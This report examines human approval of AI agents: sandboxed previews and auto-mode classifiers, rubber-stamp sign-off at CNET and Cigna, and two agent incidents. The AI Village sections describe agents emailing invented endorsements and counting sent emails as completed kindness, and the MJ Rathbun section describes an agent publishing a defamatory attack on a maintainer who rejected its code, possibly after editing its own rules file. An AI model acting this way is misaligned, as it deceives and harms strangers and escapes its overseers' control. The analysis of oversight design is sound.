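The text of a command may not reveal what it will do, as with the setup script that looks routine. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built Caper, which first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and then shows an automated approver the effects. In tests where the harmful step was inside a tool, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with the six existing systems tested. Caper blocked 1.0% of matching harmless tasks.

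A trial run like this works for files because the system can discard the copy. It can't recall an email, so Caper cuts off outside network access and reports any attempt to connect. The closest equivalent for email is a preview of the final text and the full list of recipients, which would help a reviewer notice a wrong list but not that the email is being sent on the wrong day.

### From approving to interrupting

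Developers had started to supervise the agent differently well before Anthropic changed the default. In its February study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, the share rose to more than 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Anthropic interprets the difference as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something needs correcting.

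Part of the increase may arise simply because people who run the agent without prompts have to interrupt it to redirect it, while people who approve every action can refuse a prompt. The comparison is also between different people, and those who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start or given it harder tasks.

Users most often interrupted the agent to give it missing technical information or corrections (32%), followed by cases where it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Most interruptions don't appear to have been last-minute attempts to prevent damage. Some of the corrections may have prevented it, but the figures don't show how many.

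Interrupting an agent suits software development because developers can usually test and review code before releasing it, and can often still fix a mistake minutes after the agent makes it. With outgoing mail, a press officer would have to spot the wrong day in a notice and press "stop" before the agent sent it. Interruption can prevent a mistaken external action only if there is a delay before the action takes effect, which a veto window provides.

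The agent can also stop to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Auto mode encourages the agent to continue without asking. This saves time when the request is clear, but a question may help when it isn't. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, asking whose files to delete might have supplied the information that the classifier lacked.

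### The new default

Auto mode began as a research preview for Team plan customers, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. Anthropic later made it the default on every plan, although users and administrators can still choose manual approval. Organisations using Anthropic's configuration for US health privacy law still start in manual mode unless they choose otherwise.

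On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. But the evidence published in August concerned only Claude Code. The experiment used dangerous shell commands, so it can't show how well a classifier or a person would catch a defamatory post or an invoice with the wrong amount. Work outside programming may also lack the tests and version control that let developers find and undo mistakes.

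The company that makes Cursor, another coding tool, has made a similar change. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes a classifier that reviews actions not already covered by an approved list or an isolated environment. Unlike Claude Code's classifier, it can open project files before deciding, so it can read a script that the agent wants to run. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once for the user. Previously, some of Cursor's business customers had roughly 40% of actions blocked. The new system is the default for new users.

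These figures show that the classifier interrupts people less, but not that it stops the right actions. A block rate, like an approval rate, includes both correct decisions and mistakes. Gusto treats blocks in about 10% of its sessions as evidence that Claude Code's classifier is useful, but some of those blocks could have been false alarms.

Anthropic does not recommend auto mode for everything. In March it wrote that for someone who carefully approves every action, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". In August it still advised users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, meaning the live systems that customers or staff depend on.

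Some of the developers Vorwerck interviewed go further and review messages to other people themselves. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, uses auto mode in every session but has set it not to approve emails or Slack messages, because he doesn't like the agent to act on his behalf when he is communicating with someone else. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his own coding but returns to manual review when the agent comments on a colleague's code. Neither cites a measured error rate as a reason.

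Anthropic asks people to do a job at which the testers in its own experiment failed 86% of the time, but under different conditions. The testers clicked through dozens of routine prompts, while someone who checks a few changes to their own live system knows the system, has a stake in the outcome, and can give each request their full attention. Parasuraman's experiments offer some support for limiting checks in this way, since people monitored well when they had no competing task. Anthropic's experiment didn't test this approach, so the catch rate of a careful owner who sees only a few important prompts is unknown.

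Claude Code lets an organisation separate these requests from the rest with an "ask" rule, which forces a prompt for particular commands or tools while everything else continues in auto mode. The museum could use one for mass mailings and leave its agent free to read the calendar and edit drafts. The press officer would then see two prompts a day instead of two hundred, and would have time to open the calendar before answering.

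## Human sign-off at volume: CNET's articles and Cigna's claims

At CNET, a technology news site, and Cigna, an American health insurer, whatever an employee approved went straight to readers or patients. By contrast, a developer who approves a bad command can often repair the damage before it affects anyone else.

### Seventy-seven finance articles

In November 2022 CNET's personal finance team began using an in-house AI tool to draft short explainers on subjects such as closing a bank account. By January the site had published 77 of them, about 1% of its output in that period. According to CNET, editors outlined each story, then expanded and edited the tool's draft before publishing it. Connie Guglielmo, the editor-in-chief, promised readers that "an editor with topical expertise" had reviewed, fact-checked and edited every story.

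One story that Guglielmo held up as an example explained compound interest. Futurism's *CNET's Article-Writing AI Is Already Publishing Very Dumb Errors* (2023) listed three mistakes in it:

- A saver who deposits $10,000 at 3% would supposedly earn $10,300 in the first year. The saver would earn $300.
- Someone with a $25,000 car loan at 4% would supposedly pay a flat $1,000 of interest a year. Borrowers usually pay interest only on what they still owe, so the amount falls as they repay the loan.
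- A one-year certificate of deposit, a savings product that ties money up for a fixed term, would supposedly compound only once. Some banks compound the interest daily or monthly.

CNET corrected these and a fourth that its own staff found, then audited the other stories. Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles* counted corrections on 41 of the 77, or 53%. Guglielmo said that only a small number needed substantial correction, but CBS News' *CNET's decision to write stories with AI backfires* notes that she gave no breakdown. The minor problems included transposed numbers and incomplete company names. A handful of stories also had sentences that closely matched other publications' wording. CNET then paused use of the tool.

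Of the stories the editors approved, 53% still had something wrong with them. The editors' catch rate is unknown because nobody has published how many errors they removed. But if all the errors came from the tool, the editors fully corrected at most 47% of the flawed drafts. That maximum assumes all 77 drafts arrived with errors and the editors fully corrected 36 of them. If some drafts arrived clean, the rate was lower. CNET published no similar audit of explainers written by people, so it is unclear how much worse this was than its usual standard.

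The workload doesn't look impossible, since 77 stories between November and mid-January is about seven a week for the whole team. The editors may have had little time left over from their other work, but a reader could have caught the $10,300 error with simple arithmetic.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described a much larger approval step at Cigna. The insurer calls it PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", and it works in four steps:

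1. Cigna keeps a list of tests and procedures, with the diagnoses for which it will pay for each.
2. Software compares each claim with the list and pays automatically if the diagnosis matches.
3. If the diagnosis doesn't match, the software marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims.
4. The doctor signs off on the denials in batches, and the patient receives a letter with the doctor's signature.

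A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing fifty denials took ten seconds. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The table shows how many doctors Cigna would have needed for slower reviews, assuming that each spent 41 eight-hour days in those two months only reviewing claims.

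| Time per claim | Total hours for 300,000 claims | Full-time doctors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds, as reported | 100 | 0.3 |
| 1 minute | 5,000 | 15 |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 | 76 |
| 15 minutes | 75,000 | 229 |

One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, or nearly 3,000 per working day. Even doing nothing else at work, the director would have had less than ten seconds for each claim.

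Cigna had a financial reason not to hire the other doctors. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, with a nurse and a doctor reading the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars. Many tests cost no more than that, so before it built the system, Cigna paid for them. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the system's list. It expected to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denied claim. Proper reviews would have cost more than that, so the system saved money only if the doctors hardly looked at the claims.

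### Cigna's reply and the lawsuits

Cigna disputes this account. Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to speed up payments for a small number of relatively cheap procedures. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a joint court filing, its lawyers wrote that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and approved a denial if they agreed with it. The lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but offered no other. According to a Cigna statement in InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*, the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it, and most patients pay nothing extra after a denial.

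In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The case is relevant to AI agents even if the software only matches codes, because a person gives final approval to what the software selects.

Cigna's best defence is that comparing a code with a list takes no medical judgement, so if the list is right, a doctor needs hardly any time to confirm a mismatch. But then the doctor's signature adds nothing to the software's result, and a patient who takes the signature for a medical opinion is mistaken.

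The list can also be wrong about a particular patient. Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay because the test was not "medically necessary". On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified, and Cigna eventually paid. This is only one case, so it can't establish how often the list is wrong, but it illustrates what a doctor with the patient's file could have noticed.

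Patients filed a proposed class action against Cigna in California in 2023. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their main claim for benefits but let some of them pursue claims for breach of Cigna's duties to plan members and for unfair competition. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the judge relied on Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care. A third plaintiff withdrew in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two.

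Later that month the two sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Under the proposed timetable, the patients would ask the court on 29 October to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected, and written arguments on that request would run until March 2027. The trial was already scheduled for the end of November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut, and neither court has yet ruled on whether the doctors' signatures amounted to a review.

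### Time, information and a reason to refuse

A reviewer can become a rubber stamp for three different reasons, and fixing the wrong one achieves little.

*Too little time* is the easiest to detect, because anyone can divide the reviewer's hours by the number of items. By Cigna's figures, its reviewers had far too little time. CNET's probably had enough, and so would the museum's, with two announcements a day.

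Reviewers can also have too little information, which is a separate problem from too little time. Former Cigna employees told ProPublica that the doctors saw no patient records, and two former doctors complained that the claims lacked even basic facts such as the patient's gender. A doctor with fifteen minutes for each claim would still have had only a code to look at. CNET's errors varied in what an editor needed to catch them. The interest mistake was visible in the article itself, the one about certificates of deposit took a quick search, and the copied sentences were hard to find without a plagiarism checker. CNET had one, but said that either the editors hadn't used it properly or it had missed the matches.

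The remaining cause is that the reviewer has *no real power or incentive to refuse*. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases. A doctor who pulled a claim out of the batch would have fallen behind on the scorecard and left the company with a claim that was expensive to review. ProPublica doesn't report that Cigna punished anyone for this, but a doctor had little to gain from doing it. Wrong denials also cost the company little, because it expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

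CNET had similar but weaker incentives. The Verge reported that the site's owner, Red Ventures, published such articles to rank highly in Google searches and collect fees when readers signed up for financial products. The fee for a credit card was around $250, according to industry estimates. A correct article earned more than an incorrect one only if readers or Google noticed the difference. Editing also reduced the savings from using the tool. Techdirt's *CNET Insiders Say Tech Outlet Softened Coverage To Please Advertisers* quotes The Verge's finding that the tool's drafts took much longer to edit than a staff writer's copy.

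The museum can look for this third problem by tracing what happens when the officer refuses to release a notice. If releasing it takes one click, but holding it means filling in a form and explaining the delay to an irritated director, the officer will learn to release notices. More staff or a better screen would not change that. The director would have to make holding a notice as easy as sending it, and thank the officer for a sensible hold even when the draft turned out to be fine.

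### What the signature costs

A rubber stamp costs little in wages. If a doctor's time costs $200 an hour, a 1.2-second sign-off costs about seven cents. An organisation can keep such a step running for years without anyone questioning the expense, whereas the cost of a real review shows up in the budget straight away.

An organisation that wants real reviews but won't pay for enough reviewers will face delays. At five minutes per claim, three full-time doctors would need about four years to review Cigna's 300,000 claims from a two-month period. Rubber-stamping avoids this queue but can shift the delay to the people it harms, such as van Terheyden, who waited seven months.

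The harm from *false assurance* is harder to measure. CNET's editor told readers that someone with expertise had checked the facts, and many were reading a beginner's guide because they couldn't check the facts themselves. Without that promise, some might have looked elsewhere. An approval step can also mislead managers if they treat it as a reason not to fix the system behind it. According to someone who attended a meeting at Red Ventures, Futurism reports, the company knew before it began publishing that its tool copied and invented material.

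Reviewers can also be falsely reassured about what they are reviewing. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an exercise in which a prompt told reviewers how often a drafter made mistakes. When the prompt gave a rate of 3% and the true rate was 30%, reviewers looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. When the prompt gave the true rate, reviewers looked something up in every review and no wrong figure reached the client. Across the exercise, reviewers who looked up a line exposing the mistake always corrected it. An artificial exercise can't show how often office staff would behave like this, but it is a reason not to tell a press officer that the agent is "nearly always right" unless someone has counted its mistakes.

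The last problem with human sign-off is who gets blamed when the system fails. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the person nearest to an automated system with the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had limited control takes the blame for a failure, which protects the system and its designers.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they believed the system had too much water, when it had too little. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level that mattered, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but objects to treating them as the whole explanation.

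Cigna's denial letters each had one doctor's name at the bottom, although other people had written the list, designed the batch screen and set up the scorecard. ProPublica named three of the doctors and reported how many claims each had denied. At CNET, each story's editor shared the byline with the tool's team, and when the errors became public, a spokesperson told Futurism that "humans make mistakes, too".

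The comparison with Three Mile Island is limited because a reactor operator with a misleading gauge has seconds or minutes to act, while a doctor who signs thousands of denials a day has plenty of time to realise that something is wrong and object. Putting a name on an approval can also make the approver more careful. It is fair to blame the approver if the organisation provided enough time, information and authority to catch the mistake. Otherwise, most of the responsibility lies with whoever designed the approval step.

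### Twice the code and no more reversals

Thin review doesn't always lead to visible harm. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output. They followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they go into the product. By April 2026, developers were opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

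The company had 3.1 times as many changes but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number of changes per reviewer roughly doubled. Software did most of the extra reviewing.

| | Before the target | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
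| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

For every 100 changes in early 2025 there were about 310 a year later, so percentages show only part of what happened. The number with a reviewer's comment rose from about 39 to 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved the extra ones without comment.

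At the company, changes labelled as written by AI also took about 20% longer to get from their first human review to completion than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. Among changes that received a written comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, compared with about 63 before the rush.

Yet the share of changes that undid, or *reverted*, an earlier one fell slightly. He and his colleagues also checked whether developers had to follow their AI-written changes with more bug fixes. The developers did open more fixes within a week, but they also opened more new features, by almost the same margin.

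The steady revert rate is evidence that the company's product did not deteriorate badly after people stopped reading the code. But it is a poor measure of how well people review, because it depends on how many bad changes arrive as well as how many the reviewers stop. Suppose that 40 of every 1,000 changes are bad and reviewers catch half, so 20 get through. If better tools reduce the bad changes to 25 and reviewers catch only a fifth, 20 still get through, and the revert rate stays level even though the reviewers have become much worse. The AI reviewers may also have caught what people no longer did, in which case the company successfully replaced human review and the silent approvals added little.

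Revert counts also miss many faults, including those that developers repair with a new change instead of undoing the old one, and those that nobody has found yet. He and colleagues say their measures can't detect problems such as missed defects, service incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. They conclude that quality didn't suddenly drop, but don't rule out a slower decline. A silent approval is also ambiguous, since the reviewer may have read the change carefully and found nothing to say.

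The software company had an advantage over CNET and Cigna because its own engineers usually suffer from bad code and can undo it. Cigna's equivalent of a revert is a successful appeal, which depends on a patient deciding that a few hundred dollars is worth the trouble. If 10% of the 300,000 denials had been wrong, and 5% of the patients wrongly denied had appealed and won, Cigna would have reversed 1,500 denials, and a manager who watched only the appeals would have seen an error rate of 0.5%.

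An *audit* avoids this problem because it doesn't wait for a complaint. Someone picks approved items at random and examines each one thoroughly, as CNET did with all 77 stories after an outsider found the first errors. Under the rule in *Counting the Bandages*, an organisation can drop review altogether after enough consecutive audits without an error. The number required is three divided by the highest error rate the organisation would accept. If the museum could tolerate an error in one message in a hundred, it would need 300 clean audits. At fifty booking confirmations a day, that would take less than a week. At two public announcements a day, it would take five months, or more than four years if the museum would accept only one bad announcement in a thousand.

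## Agents that sent and published without review: AI Village and MJ Rathbun

Unlike CNET and Cigna, whose approval steps let too much through, AI Village had no approval step for email. AI Village is a public experiment in which AI agents pursue open-ended goals together. The nonprofit Sage started it in April 2025 with four agents. Each agent gets its own computer, internet access and a Google account with Gmail. Staff set a goal, usually in a single message, and then intervene as little as possible to see what the agents do alone. Every step goes into a public transcript, but in 2025 nobody had to read an email before or after it was sent. This arrangement is closest to "send silently" among the museum's four settings.

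### A refusal that became an endorsement

In October 2025, the AI Village agents' goal was to reduce global poverty. They built a website that checks whether someone qualifies for benefits, and the agents based on Anthropic's Claude models pitched it to charities. One charity, Heifer International, replied to two of the agents and turned both down.

Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that one agent told the others that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it, and that this gave them "social proof". In later emails, the agents said Heifer was deploying the tool worldwide. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, quotes another claim, that Heifer's teams had cut their manual screening time by 90%. In November the same agents promoted a puzzle game to journalists and podcast hosts, using made-up player numbers and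 testimonials.

Over two weeks, the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained false claims. They had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a person. This accidental protection lasted only until an agent learned how to find real addresses.

A press officer reading one of these emails would have seen a plausible pitch. To catch the false endorsement, the officer would have needed Heifer's actual reply, just as the museum's officer needs the calendar. A reviewer who approved the first five emails and let the rest through might also have missed the errors, because Tekofsky found that most of the agents described the game accurately at first and drifted away from the facts after five to ten emails.

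### From a goal to Rob Pike's inbox

On 22 December Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, gave ten agents the holiday goal of doing as many random acts of kindness as they could. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. The agents soon settled on sending thank-you emails, many to well-known programmers.

One went to Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language and the UTF-8 text standard. Willison (2025) reconstructed its path in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, using data that the project's website loads. The times below are in UTC on Christmas Day and come from the agent's own progress reports.

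1. *18:37.* An agent running Claude Opus 4.5 has found Pike's address. Adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, reveals the author's email. The agent has entered Pike's address in Gmail.
2. *18:39.* It has typed a subject line.
3. *18:42.* It has typed six paragraphs of thanks but has not sent them.
4. *18:43.* It has clicked "send" and checked that the number of messages in the Sent folder rose from 58 to 59. It records the act as complete and starts looking for its next recipient.

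The job took about six minutes. The agent was careful throughout, but it measured success by checking that the email was in the Sent folder, not by whether the recipient had confirmed the act. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reports a running total of 157 acts by Christmas Day and one confirmed warm reply, from a chair-caning business. By Binksmith's rule, the score was much closer to one than to 157. These figures are approximate because an AI model wrote the summary, and AI Digest warns that it may contain errors.

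Pike responded with a furious public post about the resources that AI consumes and about machines thanking him for striving for simpler software. He didn't complain of any factual error, and a reviewer who only fact-checked the email would have had no reason to stop it. Willison thinks that a thank-you note from an AI system can't feel meaningful to the person who gets it, and making the note more accurate wouldn't change that.

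Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, also wrote back to the agents, saying only "Stop." Dan Abramov told them that spamming people was not a kindness and asked them to confirm that they had discussed it.

On 26 December Binksmith told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. They stopped, but their goal still called for kindness to strangers, and they began preparing contributions to open-source software projects as another way to reach people. Thirty-seven minutes after the first instruction, Binksmith had to add a second, ruling out code contributions and comments on GitHub too.

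That afternoon they built a web form where people could ask for help, and asked Binksmith for approval. They got no answer before the day's session ended. The form was the only plan under which every recipient would have agreed to be contacted, and it was also the only one that waited for a person's approval.

### Who decides to contact a stranger

Sage had known about the autumn emails for at least a month, since Tekofsky's article appeared on 21 November. Willison objects that the article treats the false claims as the problem. He thinks agents will obviously make mistakes, and that the real fault was letting them write to strangers without any human review. He argues that a person should still decide whether to take up a stranger's time.

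Sage's case is that a benchmark can measure whether a model solves a coding problem, but not what it does with a computer, an inbox and a vague goal. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky lists results that needed contact with real people: about $2,000 raised for charity, 23 guests at an event in a San Francisco park, and 98 subscribers to one agent's newsletter within a week. AI Digest reports that when the agents organised park cleanups in early 2026, one volunteer cleaned a park in Philadelphia before the scheduled events. The project also exposed failures worth knowing about, including the growth of the Heifer story.

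Binksmith told Willison that the agents need email accounts so that Sage can observe real tasks such as running a shop. He expected the time wasted to be small, but conceded that Sage should probably have changed the instructions sooner.

This is a good argument for giving agents real accounts, but a weaker one for letting them send messages without review. If Sage had held the emails as drafts, its researchers would still have seen the invented endorsement and the decision to thank Pike. They would not have seen how the recipients reacted, but they could have collected reactions from people who had agreed to take part.

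Willison's principle also needs interpretation. For a human decision to be meaningful, a person has to choose at least the purpose of the message and the group who will get it. A museum manager who asks an agent to tell ticket holders about a closure has decided to contact those people, even if the agent looks up every name. Binksmith had decided only that the agents should be kind to "a variety of different humans". The agents chose to send email, to write to programmers, and to include Rob Pike.

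By mid-2026 Sage had begun requiring staff approval for some messages from agents. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, an agent that wants to contact a real person or post on a website meant for people must submit the recipient and the text, and staff approve the message only if it would be of substantial value to the recipient. Agents had often overestimated that value or failed to consider it. Replies to people who wrote first need no approval.

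Unlike a check for accuracy, this criterion addresses the Pike email. How much it would hinder agents' useful work is unclear. Kozobarich reports that rules against contacting strangers made outreach harder in a later fundraiser, in which the agents raised $510, compared with about $2,000 the year before. But *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) attributes most of the drop to fewer people following the project, and notes that the agents aimed most of their promotion at other AIs.

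### A code contribution and an attack

The AI Village agents bothered people while trying to please them, but in February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib. Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing charts that gets about 130 million downloads a month. The agent had submitted a change meant to make the library slightly faster. Shambaugh closed the request because Matplotlib already required a person who could show that they understood any new code.

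The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a post of about 1,100 words on its blog. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) describes how the agent accused him of prejudice, speculated that he felt threatened by AI, and presented invented details as fact. The agent linked to the post under the closed request.

The person who ran MJ Rathbun later came forward anonymously, in an account that Shambaugh reproduces. The agent used OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own computer. The operator describes three arrangements that together removed every point at which someone might have read the post before it was published.

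- *Scheduled tasks.* The operator had the agent set up cron jobs, which are commands that a computer runs at fixed times. The agent used them to check for mentions of itself, find projects, submit code and answer comments, so it could keep working without any new request from a person.
- *A public blog.* The operator told the agent to write often about its work, because reading a blog was more convenient than receiving messages. A report meant for one person therefore went to everyone.
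- *A standing answer.* When the agent brought the operator a comment from GitHub, the usual reply was along the lines of "you respond, dont ask me".

After the last of these replies, the agent began acting where it had previously proposed actions. It had been stopping to report comments before answering them, which gave the operator a chance to decide. Each time, the operator handed the decision back, until the agent had no reason to ask. That last reply covered only comments, but the agent already had permission to post to the blog, and the operator did not review the attack before it appeared there.

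The operator took one precaution, running the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. This kept the agent away from the operator's personal data but did not protect Shambaugh, because the agent could still publish.

After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running. It stayed active for six days after the attack. The operator eventually apologised to Shambaugh in case the "experiment" had personally harmed him, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

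### How autonomous the agent was

Nobody outside can check the operator's story. Shambaugh weighed three explanations and put odds on each.

| Explanation | Odds | Main evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's direction or approval | 75% | Long, researched posts appeared faster than a person could have written them, and in a style unlike the operator's. The agent later apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't fit a troll |
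| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved | 20% | The operator is anonymous, waited six days to come forward, could message the agent throughout, and may have wanted attention. No logs exist beyond the activity on GitHub |
| A person wrote the attack or prompted it by hand, posing as an agent | 5% | No attack of this kind had happened before. One study estimated that people posing as bots produced 54% of activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents |

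The agent's activity record is strong evidence against the last explanation. Shambaugh found that the account had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours into that period. But the record does little to distinguish between the first two explanations, because an agent on a schedule would leave the same trace if the operator had typed a single line telling it to hit back. Only the operator's messages could show whether that happened, and the operator is the one who supplies them. Before the operator came forward, 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* expressed more doubt, saying there was no way of knowing whether an autonomous agent was involved.

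Shambaugh also describes two versions of the 75% scenario, without giving odds for each. Both concern SOUL.md, a file that describes an OpenClaw agent's personality and that the agent can edit. MJ Rathbun's file included "Don't stand down" and an instruction to push back against people who tried to intimidate it. The operator may have written a combative file and neglected the consequences, or the agent may have rewritten the file bit by bit. The operator could not say when some of the key lines had appeared, which is consistent with the agent having added them. Misspellings such as "Your a scientific programming God!" suggest that a human wrote at least part of the file.

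The agent's exact degree of autonomy matters a great deal for choosing a level of automation, although Shambaugh thinks it hardly matters because harassment now takes little effort either way. An approval gate would have sent the draft to the operator, who in the second explanation wanted it published. The gate could have helped only if the agent was acting alone and the operator had read the draft and refused. If an operator who habitually answered "respond how you want" had refused half the time, the gate would have had a 38% chance of preventing the attack, based on Shambaugh's odds.

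### Which setting would have changed the outcome

The agents' three kinds of message failed in different ways, so the same control would not have stopped them all.

| Control | Emails with false endorsements | Thank-you email to Pike | Attack on Shambaugh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft queue | Works if the reviewer opens Heifer's reply | Works if the reviewer asks whether Pike would want it | Works if the operator reads the draft and objects |
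| Veto window | Works only if someone is watching | Same, and that person must see a reason to object | Same |
| Limit on recipients | Reduces the number of people misled | Depends on how the limit is set | No effect, since one post is enough |
| No account | Blocks the easy route | Blocks the easy route | Blocks the blog, but also the agent's legitimate work |

Reviewing a draft queue would have taken Sage's staff about an hour and a half a day, assuming three minutes for each of 300 emails over ten working days. Most of that reading would have been unnecessary, because a reviewer could have rejected the whole campaign after seeing the first few pitches. But reviewers would also have needed to know what to look for. Binksmith admitted that people had reacted more negatively than Sage would have predicted, so in December its staff might well have approved the email to Pike.

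A veto window suits people who are paying attention. Sage's staff normally send the agents only a few messages a week, and Pike's email went out on Christmas Day. MJ Rathbun worked through the night for an operator who preferred to read about its activities afterwards. In both cases, a thirty-minute window would have expired before anyone noticed. But a blog post about a rejected code change isn't urgent, so the operator could have set the window to several days without losing anything.

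Whether a limit on recipients would have helped depends on how it was set. Pike was the third person the agent thanked that morning, so a cap of five strangers a day would have let his email through. A cap of ten for the whole goal would have stopped this agent on the first day, when it sent eleven, but Sage's ten agents could still have sent a hundred emails between them. A better limit would have followed from the condition Binksmith set in the kickoff message, which no software enforced. After five messages, an agent could send no more until a recipient had confirmed that one was welcome.

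Limiting the number of messages is the wrong control for public posts, because a single post can do harm, as MJ Rathbun's post about one person did. A rule that holds any post naming a private individual for review would have caught it and still let the agent write about its bug fixes. The operator could also have made the blog private, which would have served the blog's stated purpose equally well.

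### Instructions and access

Sage first responded with an instruction, which seems to have worked, since the agents stopped their email campaign once Binksmith told them to. Instructions are quick to write and can state a purpose that password settings can't express. But someone has to think of the instruction in time, and it has to cover whatever the agent tries next, as the second message about GitHub showed.

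MJ Rathbun's file included the instruction "Don't be an asshole" under the heading "The Only Real Rule", but the agent published the attack. The file also encouraged strong opinions and free speech, so the agent had to choose between conflicting instructions. Because the agent had permission to rewrite the file, the file was a poor place for the only rule protecting other people.

Willison first thought that Sage should have disabled the agents' Google accounts instead of asking them not to send email. He then realised that this wouldn't be enough, because agents with an unrestricted browser could register for free webmail elsewhere. Sage would still have to tell them not to email people.

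Removing an agent's account still makes it harder for the agent to contact people, because it has to create a new account first and may fail. An agent that finds Gmail open needs only six minutes to write to a stranger. In September 2025, CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, hampered the AI Village agents' efforts to recruit people for an experiment, according to AI Digest. More capable agents may get past CAPTCHAs, so an organisation that needs a guarantee also has to restrict which sites the agent's computer can reach.

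Removing an agent's access to an account can also stop its useful work, because the same account often serves good and bad purposes. The AI Village agents used their Google accounts to sign up for a newsletter service and a T-shirt printer. MJ Rathbun submitted code, answered comments and published its blog through the same GitHub tools. Closing the GitHub account would have prevented the attack but also ended the agent's job.

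A narrower restriction can often do better than either. Under Sage's December rule, agents may write only to people who have written to them. A mail server could enforce this by searching the inbox for the recipient's address, then sending replies at once and holding everything else for a person to review. It would have held the email to Pike, however kind the agent judged it to be. MJ Rathbun's operator could have let the agent prepare code in its own copy of a project and submitted each change personally. This is level 4 on the 1978 scale, and it would also have given Matplotlib the human contributor it required.

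If staff deny a request in Sage's newer approval tool, the system prompts the agent not to send the message, but the agent still has access to its email account and could send it anyway. That may be acceptable in an experiment on how agents behave.

### What the recipients paid

Binksmith was probably right that the thank-you emails wasted little time. If each of the 157 recipients spent a minute on one, they lost less than three hours in total. Sage could see that total, but a well-known programmer sees only one inbox, which any number of other projects can also fill with messages that take almost no effort to send.

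Reviewing code takes much longer than deleting an email. Shambaugh had spent more time describing and measuring the proposed speed improvement than he would have needed to make it himself. He did so because the maintainers reserve some easy tasks for beginners, who learn by doing them and may stay with the project. If an agent completes such a task, a beginner can't learn from it. Even correct code would have been unwelcome, as accurate praise was to Pike, and software tests can't detect whether a contribution is welcome. The maintainers later decided against the change anyway, because the speed gain was too fragile and varied between machines.

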